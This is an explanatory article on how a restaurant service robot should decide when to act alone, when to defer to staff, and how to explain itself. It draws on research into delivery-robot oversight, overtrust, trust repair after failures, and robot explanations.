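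Some versions of the method tolerate limited change. The one in *When Environments Shift* (2026) keeps its guarantee as long as conditions don't move further than a set distance from the examples. Somebody still has to choose that distance, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the slow uptake of these methods to the difficulty of measuring such shifts. The method may hold up better than the theory guarantees, though. Wang and colleagues kept the cut-off from their first simulated world and used it in a second, with a different layout and different objects. They set a target of 95% success and got 98.1% over 80 missions. This is encouraging, but it is one small test and doesn't extend the guarantee.

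A restaurant can add an alarm that doesn't depend on the shortlist. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that look for inconsistent movements or a lack of progress without needing examples of past failures. A robot that has spent a minute edging back and forth in front of a pushchair should call a waiter, even if its planner's confidence score is high.

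### How far delivery robots depend on people

A robot can ask a person for help or hand over a decision only if someone is available to respond. Pavement delivery provides the best current evidence of how often that person is needed, although most of the figures come from the companies that run the robots. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that Woowa Brothers, the company behind the Korean food platform Baemin, runs more than 20 robots in Seoul. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level since the service began in February 2025, and one remote worker can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

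*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) repeats a company's figure, which is a share of the distance travelled, not of trips. On a two-kilometre trip, the other 0.8% is 16 metres, about the width of a busy road, so a remote worker could steer the robot across one such road on every trip and the company could still report 99.2%. The article's headline claims that staff steer the robot through every crosswalk, but the company's numbers don't show where people stepped in. A buyer should ask how many interventions there are per delivery and what prompted them.

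Counts of remote interventions can also miss help from workers on the street. During fieldwork in Seoul, Cheon and Shin found workers following supposedly autonomous robots on foot, wearing casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. The workers carried controllers to adjust the robots' speed and route. When a customer came to collect an order, they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if the customer got stuck.

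Rojas reports that, in the United States, new navigation software from Serve Robotics cut supervisors' interventions by a third and raised robots' speed in difficult, crowded places by more than 50%. Interventions may have fallen because the robots became more capable or because they asked for help less often, so the figure means little without the number of collisions and near misses. The higher speed also leaves people less time to step in.

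Remote staff can't help when the robot doesn't detect that it needs them. After a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles, the company said nobody had been steering it remotely. The robot's system for predicting what pedestrians will do and giving way to them had instead put it in his path.

### Whether a person can step in

Woowa Brothers attributes its gains to a system that gives remote workers a task only when a robot needs help, so they no longer watch every robot continuously. This is a sensible use of their attention, but a worker who hasn't been watching has to work out what is happening before she can help. She may also be helping another robot when the call comes in. If each robot needs one minute of help an hour, at random times, the chance of this is about 3% when she covers three robots and about 27% when she covers 20. The true chance is probably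 higher, because rain or a lunchtime crowd will stop several robots at once.

For some decisions, even a supervisor with nothing else to do is too slow. A robot moving at one metre per second reaches a child two metres away in two seconds, which is hardly enough time for anyone to look at a screen and understand it, so the robot has to stop by itself. Handing a decision to a person works only if the robot can wait safely until that person is ready, so the restaurant needs to decide in advance what the robot does while it waits.

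Leaving the wrong decision to a robot can be disastrous. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that misread its situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. An action that is usually cautious, such as pulling over, can be dangerous in some situations. Similarly, a restaurant robot can usually stop safely, but not when it is halfway through the kitchen door.

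The waiters' problem is different because the robot is nearly always right. If it asks them to approve all 400 dishes, they will correctly press "yes" 398 times a night, and after a week few of them will still be reading the screen. People who have seen a machine succeed tend to depend on it too much, and a waiter who approves a wrong dish may also be blamed for the robot's mistake. The guarantee is also weaker, because Ren and colleagues assume that the person helping the robot answers correctly.

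The restaurant can make it harder for waiters to say "yes" carelessly. It can limit questions to the eight dishes that matter, and have the waiter read the allergy from the kitchen's ticket and enter it instead of pressing a button to approve. An unanswered question should never count as approval. The manager also needs to find out how many errors the waiters catch. Real errors happen only about once every 25 nights, which is too rare to measure this, but she can have the kitchen mislabel a few harmless dishes each month, count how many the waiters miss, and remove those before they reach a guest.

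### Settings for the restaurant

The robot should act alone when the child is in the aisle, because there is no time for anything else. It should stop early, stay stopped until the child is clear, and call a waiter if it is blocking an exit. It can also choose the serving order, within whatever fairness rule the guests have accepted, and report the waiting times each week.

The robot should ask first about every allergy dish and leave it in the kitchen until a waiter has checked it. Because the robot's trays are open, the waiter should also be at the table when the dish arrives. Staff should decide whether a guest has had enough to drink, though the robot can carry a drink once one of them has approved it. If the restaurant is too short of staff on a Friday to answer the robot's questions, it should give the robot less to do that night. Otherwise, the robot would have to decide more by itself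 when the room is fullest.

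## How unexpected behaviour and failure change trust

Even with sensible settings, the robot will sometimes surprise people. Suppose it stands still when somebody wants it to move. It may have malfunctioned because a motor failed. It may be acting correctly but surprisingly because it has detected a toddler under a table, out of the guests' sight. It may be working as designed but breaching a social norm by parking with its trays against a diner's shoulder. Or it may be refusing a waiter's instruction to take an allergy dish that nobody has checked. These events can look alike from across the room, but they don't all show that the robot is unreliable. The table gives their likely effects. The effects on physical safety are mostly inferred, because the experiments below measured opinions and choices, not injuries.

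| Event | Understanding | Comfort | Willingness to rely on it | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | People see that something is wrong, but often not what | Irritation, or alarm if food falls | Falls, and should fall if the fault may recur | The robot may hit someone or block the aisle |
| Correct but surprising act | People don't know the fact that prompted it | Unease until the reason becomes clear | May fall although the robot did well | Someone may freeze or step into its new path |
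| Breach of a social norm | The movement is clear, but it seems rude | Falls, even if the food arrives | Guests may avoid it while staff go on using it | Someone may jerk away into a hot dish |
| Refusal | People can't tell whether it can't or won't | Annoyance, or embarrassment in front of others | Falls sharply, but may recover | Someone may try to force it, or may need help that it withholds |

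### What each kind of surprise does

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot in a laboratory. In three of the puzzles, the researchers made the robot freeze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or fail to grip one. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. After a misplaced or missed piece, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged that something might have gone wrong than if it carried on. An acknowledgement made no clear difference after a freeze, perhaps because a freeze looks much like an ordinary pause.

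A robot can also lose people's trust while doing its job. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite earlier research on navigation in which entering people's personal space reduced trust in a robot more than stopping abruptly or taking a corner badly. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more public example. In September 2022, a delivery robot paused at a line of police tape and then drove on into the crime scene. Its wheels and steering presumably worked, but it had crossed a barrier that almost any adult would respect, and a video of the incident spread widely.

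Refusals are harder to judge, because the robot may be right. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a fire because it was leading somebody else out of the building. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", and the other half learned the reason. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4.26 without the reason and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 in the first group and 7.89 in the second. The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but seems to have helped trust recover. A longer questionnaire showed less difference between the groups, with average scores falling by about six points in both.

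A waiter whose robot won't carry an unchecked dish to a guest with an allergy may likewise be annoyed at first, whatever explanation the screen shows, and accept the refusal later. The restaurant shouldn't abandon a good rule because of complaints on the first night.

A person close to the robot must first decide where to step. If a guest and the robot are two metres apart, each moving towards the other at one metre per second, she has one second to guess which way it will turn before they meet. If she steps to the side it is turning towards, they are still on course to collide. If she freezes, a robot that predicted she would keep walking may turn into the space she hasn't left. The airport cleaning robot that moved into the path of a mother and child created this kind of danger without hitting anyone. Too much or too little trust can add to the danger, since a guest who is sure the robot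 will stop may not move, and one who fears it may jump back into a waiter carrying hot plates.

### Measuring trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, while Webb and colleagues interrupted a game to ask participants a single question. Researchers can also observe whether people hand over a task, follow the robot's advice or check its work. Some also record heart rate or eye movements, but these are difficult to interpret because a fast pulse, for example, could come from fear, excitement or physical exertion.

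People may do what a robot asks even when they rate it as less trustworthy. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 participants met a home robot that either worked properly or was visibly faulty, and it then made some odd requests. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* lists requests that included pouring orange juice into a plant pot, throwing away unopened letters and logging in to a password-protected laptop. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults had little effect on whether they did as it asked. Altogether, 27 of the 40 poured the juice. The type of request mattered more, particularly whether its effects were reversible.

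The 27 participants did not necessarily trust the robot's judgment. They were guests in an unfamiliar house and may have assumed that the researchers could spare a plant. People also comply out of politeness or curiosity. Conversely, someone may rate a robot highly but never use it because walking to the kitchen is quicker. A questionnaire measures what people think of the robot, but their behaviour also depends on the alternatives and on what they stand to lose.

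A single trust score can hide differences in how people rate a robot's qualities. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) used 14 questions about qualities ranging from friendliness to reliability. After one robot failed and apologised, its scores for warmth and communication returned to the high 70s out of 100, but those for competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. A restaurant that averaged the two groups of scores would overestimate people's confidence in the robot's deliveries.

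The restaurant should therefore ask waiters how reliable they think the robot is at each task, and also count how often they check a dish against the kitchen's ticket. The count is more informative if the manager also knows which dishes were wrong, because checking every dish or none suggests that waiters can't tell when to rely on the robot.

### Calibration in numbers

Suppose the robot's screen also tells the waiter which guest at the table ordered each dish, and it is right 90% of the time. Over 1,000 dishes, 100 suggestions are wrong. Forty of these mistakes are obvious, because the waiter remembers taking the order or the guest is shaking his head. If the waiters still follow 99% of the suggestions, they are overtrusting the robot, because even if all ten suggestions they reject are obviously wrong, they have followed 90 wrong ones, including 30 that were obviously wrong.

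With the information they have, the waiters would do best to reject the 40 suggestions that are visibly wrong and follow the other 960. If they instead rejected 100 at random because the robot is right 90% of the time, they would throw out about 90 right suggestions to catch ten wrong ones. Rejecting only the 40 would mean following 96% of suggestions, which hardly differs from 99%, but only 60 wrong ones would get past them. The manager therefore needs to know how often waiters follow the robot when it is wrong, because most of the problem doesn't show in the overall rate.

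How reliable a robot has to be also depends on the alternative. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hospital job in which people could send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). It would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand.

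The researchers inferred from 16 people's choices when their trust was high or low. When it was high, people sent the robot on every easy delivery and 91% of hard ones. They may have had sensible reasons to do so, since steering took effort, they also had a counting task, and their pay was fixed. But the researchers had told them to maximise their points, and by that standard they relied on the robot too much. They were also wrong to treat hard deliveries as riskier, since the robot failed equally often on both.

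### Following a robot that is wrong

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on overtrust. Paul Robinette and his colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and had a robot lead them to a meeting room. Some saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice, and others heard that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off the smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the meeting room door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back, away from the signposted door they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed its directions, although half had just seen it go into the wrong room.

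In further tests, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. People then began to question it, but some still followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way. This surprised the researchers, because people in earlier computer simulations had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes.

Other possible explanations for the result are that the volunteers assumed a university wouldn't put them in danger, or that they thought a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" had information about a closer exit. In a real fire, they might have had more reason to fear a mistake but less time to think about it. Wagner (2024), one of the researchers, still concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots.

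Later work in calmer settings partly supports him. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined what people do when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Many participants were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether it disclosed a little or a lot about itself. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that younger adults lost trust in a bathing robot when it began to make errors, then regained it while the errors continued. These adults may have become careless or learned that these particular errors did no harm.

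People don't comply with every robot, though. Robohub's *In automation we trust* reports on a student project by Serena Booth, whose robot asked people to let it into a student residence. People on their own let it in 19% of the time, and groups did so 71% of the time. A restaurant that tests its robot on one guest at a time could therefore misjudge how a table of six will respond.

### When a pleasant robot is wrong

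An attentive robot can keep people's trust high even when it performs poorly. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sent 80 students to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them crack a code, taking turns with a robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog found useful cubes for half the students and mostly failed for the other half. In each group, half the students had a dog that followed them around, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. For the rest, the dog kept its distance and ignored their results.

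Each student then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog's answer to each, which was wrong on five of them. Students whose dog had been incompetent and inattentive gave it lower trust scores and copied fewer of its wrong answers. Students whose dog had been incompetent but attentive trusted and copied it about as much as students with a competent dog did. In interviews, 68% of the students with the incompetent but attentive dog expressed high trust in it, compared with 30% of those with the incompetent and inattentive dog.

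The questionnaire result is stronger than the behavioural one, which barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students also knew that the dog was still in training, and little depended on the puzzles. Even those with a competent dog had little reason to copy it, because finding cubes is no evidence of skill at visual puzzles. Similarly, a restaurant robot that greets guests by name may still be unable to check their food for nuts.

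### Showing that the robot is unsure

Showing people when a robot is struggling might help prevent overtrust. Yu and colleagues tried this on a university campus in Sydney with a machine that looked like a delivery robot. It stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it, as if it couldn't tell whether to go on, and binocular-like lenses flipped open. People who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle, with the puzzling area coloured in, and a request for help. Most helpers told the robot to keep going, while a few cleared the path or pushed the robot.

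Over 15.5 hours, the researchers recorded passers-by helping the robot 29 times. They interviewed 24 people who had interacted with the robot and 21 who had noticed it but moved on. Ten participants said the experience increased their trust, six reported no real change and one trusted the robot less. Some thought it intelligent of the robot to recognise its uncertainty and ask for help. Others were relieved that it still needed people, and many found the encounter funny or cute.

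These results are weak evidence about the average pedestrian. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed the robot during the study, so those who helped were unusually curious or kind. Several who walked on thought the robot was somebody else's property and that they shouldn't touch it. The helpers also weren't waiting for a delivery, and they saw the robot set off again soon after they spoke to it. A guest waiting for a hot meal may find the robot's hesitation less appealing.

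The extra trust was also probably unwarranted. Hidden researchers were driving the robot and opening the lenses, so it had not recognised its own uncertainty or understood the answers. Even if it had worked autonomously, people would have been justified in trusting it more to ask for help, but not to cross puddles. The restaurant's robot could usefully show a waiter when it can't decide between two tables, provided that the signal matches a measured chance of error.

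### What helps after one failure

Research on repairing trust usually compares four kinds of message. An apology expresses regret, a denial blames something other than the robot, a promise commits the robot to doing better, and an explanation gives the cause. Mangalindan and colleagues tested versions of all four in their hospital simulation, combining the apology with a promise. Their model estimates how likely a person's trust is to stay high, or to rise from low to high, after a failure followed by each message. The last column of the table extends those estimates to three failures in a row for someone who starts with high trust.

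| Message | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Still high after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% | 68% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% | 57% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% | 47% |
| Apology with promise | 67% | 4% | 33% |

Of the messages, denial preserved trust best and a long explanation restored it best. But a successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, twice as often as the best message did. The estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people, and every failure those people saw came with a message. The three-failure figures also assume that a message works as well the third time as the first, which it probably doesn't.

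Other experiments have been less favourable to denial. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which an apology that accepted the blame worked better than a denial, and in which a denial was sometimes worse than no repair. The difference may depend partly on whether people can check the facts. The hospital robot blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient, and the participants couldn't check whether this was true. A guest who has just watched the restaurant's robot spill soup on the table won't believe that somebody else was at fault. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot made the mistake, but see no ethical problem if it truthfully reports that it didn't.

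In earlier studies that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, but if the robot failed again, trust fell further than if it had not responded to the first failure. The restaurant's robot misdelivers about two dishes a night, so if it promised the waiters each time that this wouldn't happen again, it would break the promise after about half an evening on average.

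### What helps after several failures

Apologies and other verbal attempts to repair trust seem to become less effective as a robot's failures accumulate. In an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, described in the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Robert compared this to "three strikes and you're out", though the responses may still have had some effect.

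Trust doesn't necessarily collapse when a robot fails repeatedly. In the tangram experiment, trust fell most after the first failure and changed little after the next two. The robot completed a puzzle without a mistake between failures, which may have helped. Whether it repeated the same failure or made a different one had no clear effect on trust. People judged the robot less intelligent when its second failure was of a new kind, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

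Naderi and colleagues studied how 30 students' trust in a four-legged robot changed when it succeeded, failed and apologised. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a store. It displayed a happy face after a success and a sad one after a failure, when it also apologised and asked for a second chance. The researchers measured trust out of 100 at each stage.

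| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

After one failure, 90% of the students were willing to give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% were after two. Because every student received the apology, the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it. Some of the recovery may have come from the passing of time. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology, and several such students said they would rather the robot corrected its mistake. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the preference is reasonable.

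Other studies also suggest that action repairs trust better than words. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than those that waited for approval. In *Human Trust in Robots When Performing a Service*, Byrne and Marín had a small Lego robot try to fetch a cup. People who saw it drop the cup and say "sorry" became less inclined to trust robots, while those who saw it get help from a second robot and then deliver the cup became more inclined to. The comparison is crude because the task failed in one case and succeeded in the other. Still, a guest who gets the wrong curry mainly wants the right one, so the restaurant should send that before working on the robot's facial expression.

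### Repair when the robot is no better

There is a strong argument against trying to regain people's trust before the manufacturer has fixed the fault. An apology can make people rely on the robot more without making its next delivery safer. In the tangram experiment, a vague admission that something might have gone wrong raised trust about as much as an accurate diagnosis, even though the robot that gave the diagnosis usually also corrected its mistake. A manufacturer could therefore be tempted to improve the apology instead of fixing the fault. Esterwood argues that robots should master a task before they try to repair trust in how they do it. Ayanna Howard, who worked on the smoke experiment, would go further and have robots reduce people's trust when that trust puts them at risk. Researchers call this trust dampening, and it can be as simple as displaying the robot's limits or how confident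 it is.

People may lose more trust than a failure warrants. If a robot brings a guest three dishes and one is wrong, she has seen it fail a third of the time, though its real error rate is one in 200. If she then won't let it bring her bread, her trust is too low for that task, and telling her the real rate would correct it without any improvement in the robot. Low trust can also harm staff. Robert warns that workers who avoid a robot may perform worse and could even lose their jobs as a result. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for "good enough" trust, which lets people keep working with the robot, rather than trying to restore all of it.

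Both arguments are sound, but for different starting points. Repairing trust helps when trust has fallen below the robot's reliability, but does harm when it raises trust above that level. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "justified trust" for confidence in a robot that can do what people expect and tells them enough to understand its behaviour. By that standard, the restaurant's robot may always express regret for a spilled drink, since the guest deserves courtesy whether or not the robot has improved. It should promise better service only if somebody has fixed the cause. After a mistake with an allergy dish, it shouldn't try to win back trust in its allergy deliveries, because a waiter has to check those anyway.

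The manager can test a new message with her monthly batch of mislabelled dishes. If the waiters catch fewer of the dishes after the robot starts apologising, the apology has made them less careful, even if they like it.

She also needs a rule for when to stop repairing trust and start investigating. Naderi and colleagues suggest that after about two failures a robot should switch to a mode in which a person confirms its work. Applied to the whole restaurant, this would be far too strict, because a robot that averages two errors a night would reach the limit on about 59% of nights. If errors were independent, two wrong dishes at the same table of four would happen only about once in 67 nights. When it happens more often, the errors probably have a common cause, and waiters should check every dish until somebody finds it.

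## When a robot should explain itself, and what it should say

The restaurant's robot can't truthfully explain a run of wrong dishes until somebody finds the cause. But for most of its surprising behaviour, the software already has the reason. For example, the robot stopped because its scanner detected a child in the aisle, or it stayed in the kitchen because nobody had checked an allergy dish. The restaurant still has to decide whether the robot should give that reason, and if so, when, to whom, how and in what words.

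### Whether to explain

A robot that explained every turn would soon irritate diners, so the restaurant needs to know which events call for an explanation. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos and asked after each one whether and how the robot should communicate. The study's data repository, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), lists the scenes, which include a failed grasp, a broken wrist, an inefficient route, a breach of conversational norms and four ordinary successes. For every kind of event except success, an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. According to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a news item from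 his doctoral training centre, in many scenes people preferred an explanation to an apology or a plain statement of what had happened.

People watching a video have nothing else to do, so they may want more explanation than a busy waiter would. But a larger experiment, *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020), also found that people want an explanation when a robot fails. Its 372 participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup, without knowing that the cup was slightly out of reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the six versions it also shook its head. Viewers of every version thought that the robot should explain. Many took the head shake for disobedience and were unclear about the purpose of the arm movement.

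Participants most often wanted an explanation because the robot hadn't done what they expected (26%). Another 22% wanted to know whether it could and would do the job correctly. About 12% wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 6% wanted to correct their own request. These last two reasons show that a useful explanation helps people fix the problem. If the robot says "The cup is out of my reach" instead of "I can't do that", the person knows to move the cup.

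Explaining ordinary behaviour seems to achieve less. In Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues' *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 92 people watched clips of two simulated robots playing a complicated form of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. The explanations made a robot seem livelier and more human-like, but weren't enough to change how competent, intelligent, likeable or safe people thought it was. A restaurant gains little from a livelier robot that interrupts conversations, so its robot should make routine deliveries quietly and explain itself only when it does something surprising, refuses a request or fails.

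### When to explain

If a robot explains only its surprising actions, its software has to predict which ones will surprise people. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) first tested whether people want explanations for the actions that surprise them. They gave 33 students, researchers and lecturers a picture of a kitchen robot and descriptions of unexpected things it did. In one scene, somebody asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher without the cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

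Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. For example, if half the people at one level of surprise want an explanation, about 77% at the next level will. The estimate comes from only 120 answers, and the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6, but the direction of the effect is clear.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a procedure for detecting surprising actions. It works on a belief-desire-intention robot, whose software keeps separate records of what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it has to achieve (desires) and which plans it has committed itself to (intentions). Each plan has a trigger, conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it, and a sequence of steps. Some steps are themselves smaller plans. The procedure runs as follows:

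1. For each action, the software keeps a list of the actions that people expect to come next.
2. When the robot adopts a plan, the software goes through the plan's actions in neighbouring pairs.
3. It checks whether the second action in each pair is on the first action's list.
4. If it isn't, the software marks the second action for an explanation and adds it to the list.

Suppose a waiter loads a dish for a guest with an allergy and sends the robot to table 12. The list for "load the tray" contains only "drive to the table", but the robot's plan is to drive to the checking counter. Because that action isn't on the list, the software marks it and the robot explains it before setting off. The next time, the robot drives to the counter without explaining. If all the lists start empty, the robot explains everything once, so a designer would normally enter the obvious pairs of actions beforehand.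 Anyone building this should follow the paper's pseudocode, because one sentence in the text states the check in step 3 backwards.

The procedure suits a household better than a restaurant. It assumes that a person who has heard an explanation won't need it again, but in a restaurant the next person to see the same action may not have heard it. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping separate lists for different users. A restaurant could do that for its waiters and go back to the starting list whenever new guests sit down. The procedure also uses only the order of actions, so driving to table 12 after loading a tray always counts as expected, even if table 9 ordered first and its guests are getting angry. The designer would need a separate check for such surprises, such as comparing waiting times.

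A robot can also explain a failure before it happens. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to fetch a screw and put it in a tray while an experimenter interfered. One version reported only that it couldn't complete its task. A second waited until an action failed, then named the action. A third continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether the tray was within reach, and spoke as soon as one proved false.

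When the tray was too far away, 81% of those who heard the early explanation identified the problem, compared with 39% for the late explanation and 33% for the bare report. Average trust out of 7 was 4.47, 4.08 and 3.66 respectively, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred the early version. The experiment can't show how much of this came from timing, because the early explanation also named the underlying cause and the late one didn't. Some participants also thought a delay was reasonable if the robot used it to try to solve the problem. The restaurant robot could take a few seconds to look for another aisle before calling a waiter, as long as it isn't blocking anybody.

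An explanation given before the robot acts can prevent harm by giving people a chance to notice an error. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes a driverless car that tells its passenger it will continue over a crossing because it has detected no pedestrian. A passenger who sees a pedestrian can then press the emergency brake. If the restaurant robot's screen shows "no allergy on this order" before a guest takes the plate, a guest with an allergy can object. This is only a backup, because the guest may not read the screen.

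When a robot refuses to do something, it should give its reason at the same time. In the firefighting game, giving the reason didn't prevent the first drop in trust, but it helped trust recover later. Webb and colleagues also asked players whether the robot had integrity and acted as part of the team. By the end, both scores had risen among players who got the reason and fallen among those who didn't.

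### Who needs the explanation

When a robot stops, the waiter, the guest and the passer-by may need different explanations. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had seen or read about household robots at work. The largest group of questions, at 21.4%, was about details of what the robot had done, while 12.6% were about what else it could do and only 9.8% were about why it had done something. People new to robots asked more about simple facts, while those with experience asked more about how the robot made decisions or would cope with difficulties.

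Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. Questions about what it would do if something went wrong, and how it made sure that it was acting correctly, scored highest. Questions about why it had acted scored second-lowest. Explanations of why did very well in the 2024 video study, but that study was about how a robot should respond to a particular event, often an awkward one, whereas the later study invited any question about household tasks that mostly went smoothly. In the restaurant, the robot should explain why it acted as it did after a surprise, and the staff should be able to tell guests beforehand what happens if it meets a child or carries the wrong dish.

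A robot shouldn't always give guests the full explanation it gives staff. If it announces at the table that a guest's drink needs approval because he may be drunk, it explains the delay but also humiliates him. A screen in the bar can show staff the reason, while the robot tells the guest only that somebody will come over.

Passers-by are the hardest people to reach with an explanation. Zhu and colleagues point out that an explanation after the event assumes the person still has access to the robot. The company that runs it, its engineers and perhaps a court have that access, but a pedestrian who jumped out of its way or a guest who was on her way to the toilet has usually gone. Even a perfect stored explanation comes too late to help them decide where to step.

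### Words, signals and movement

Having the robot speak while it moves solves only part of this problem. Zhu and colleagues note that people wearing headphones or standing in a noisy place may not hear a spoken message, that people with poor sight may miss a visual one, and that some people don't speak the robot's language. Visual messages also work badly in the dark. A restaurant can be both noisy and dark on a busy evening. The robot should therefore both show and speak any message that somebody must act on, and it should remain safe even if nobody notices the message.

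Legible motion, movement that quickly shows an onlooker what the robot intends, can partly replace words. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a car's turn signal, which shows other drivers that the car will turn but not why. A passer-by needs to know which side the robot will pass on, but seldom needs to know the reason.

Suppose a guest and the robot are six metres apart and approaching each other at one metre per second each, so they will meet in three seconds. If the robot starts moving to the right immediately, she has all three seconds to react, instead of the one second she would have if it kept to the middle of the aisle until they were two metres apart. Shifting half a metre sideways over three metres adds only about four centimetres to the robot's path. A robot that has stopped for a child shouldn't creep forward, because that contradicts the signal it gave by stopping.

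According to the research that Zhu and colleagues review, people tend to feel safer and more comfortable around legible robots. Researchers have measured legibility by asking people to predict a robot's next movement. A restaurant manager can do the same by filming the robot as it approaches several turns, stopping each video two seconds before the turn and asking guests which way the robot will go. If there are two possible directions and only about half the guests are right, they are guessing.

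Movement can still mislead people. Zhu and colleagues imagine a robot that tries to stay visible to a person at a bus stop, but blocks her view of the bus numbers and frightens her with its attention. In another example, a legged robot bumps into someone at a corner and sits down to show that it is harmless, but this alarms the person. Movement also shows where a robot is going much better than it shows why the robot can't get there. In the failed handover, the robot's arm moved towards the cup, but people couldn't tell that the cup was too far away.

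### What to put in the explanation

Participants in Wang and colleagues' survey also rated six explanations of each surprising action. The differences were large.

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
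| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

People could already see what the robot was doing and knew what they had asked for, so explanations that repeated either told them almost nothing. They wanted the fact they were missing, which in the dishwasher scene was that the door was closed. Adding other information to that fact made an explanation less useful, but it was still much more useful than one that gave no reason.

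Wang and colleagues' second procedure builds an explanation of this kind. In the restaurant, the robot's larger plan is to deliver a dish, on the conditions that table 12 ordered it and that the ticket shows an allergy. This plan contains a smaller one, to have the dish checked, on the condition that nobody has checked it yet. The smaller plan has three steps: drive to the counter, call a waiter and record the waiter's check. The procedure then works like this:

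1. The software collects the conditions of the smaller plan and of every larger plan that contains it. Here there are three.
2. Starting with the surprising action, it goes through the remaining steps and asks whether each one changes any of those conditions. Driving to the counter doesn't, and neither does calling a waiter. Recording the check does, because the dish is then no longer unchecked.
3. It stops at that step and returns the conditions together with the steps up to that point.

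The robot can turn the result into a sentence that tells the listener the reason and what will happen next: "This dish for table 12 is for a guest with an allergy and nobody has checked it, so I'm taking it to the counter for a waiter to check."

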